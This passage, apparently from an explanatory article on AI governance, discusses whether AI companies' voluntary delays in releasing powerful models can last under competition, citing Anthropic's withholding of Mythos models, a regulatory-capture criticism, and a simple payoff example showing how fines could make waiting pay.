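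It is less clear whether the companies have also admitted that such restraint does not last. Anthropic kept the unguarded Mythos models from the public for at least six months. No law or agreement required this, but Anthropic thought it was ahead at the time. For the most capable models, its policy commits it to a delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. No one yet knows whether it would hold back a profitable model after a competitor had released an equally dangerous one.

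The admission also hurts the speakers less than it seems to. A rule that binds every company takes away less of a leader's advantage than stopping alone would, and it may be harder for small competitors to follow. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. But Amodei wants the government to be able to stop his own company's training runs, which would be odd if his only aim were to hold back competitors.

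A law could use fines to make companies wait when their own policies cannot. In the earlier example of two companies that each have a chatbot ready, the second company follows the first because it earns 8 by releasing and only 7 by waiting. A fine worth more than 1 would make it better off waiting. Altman and Brockman's agreement would also need such a penalty, as well as a measure of ability that companies could not manipulate. Kaplan doubts that they have found such a measure.
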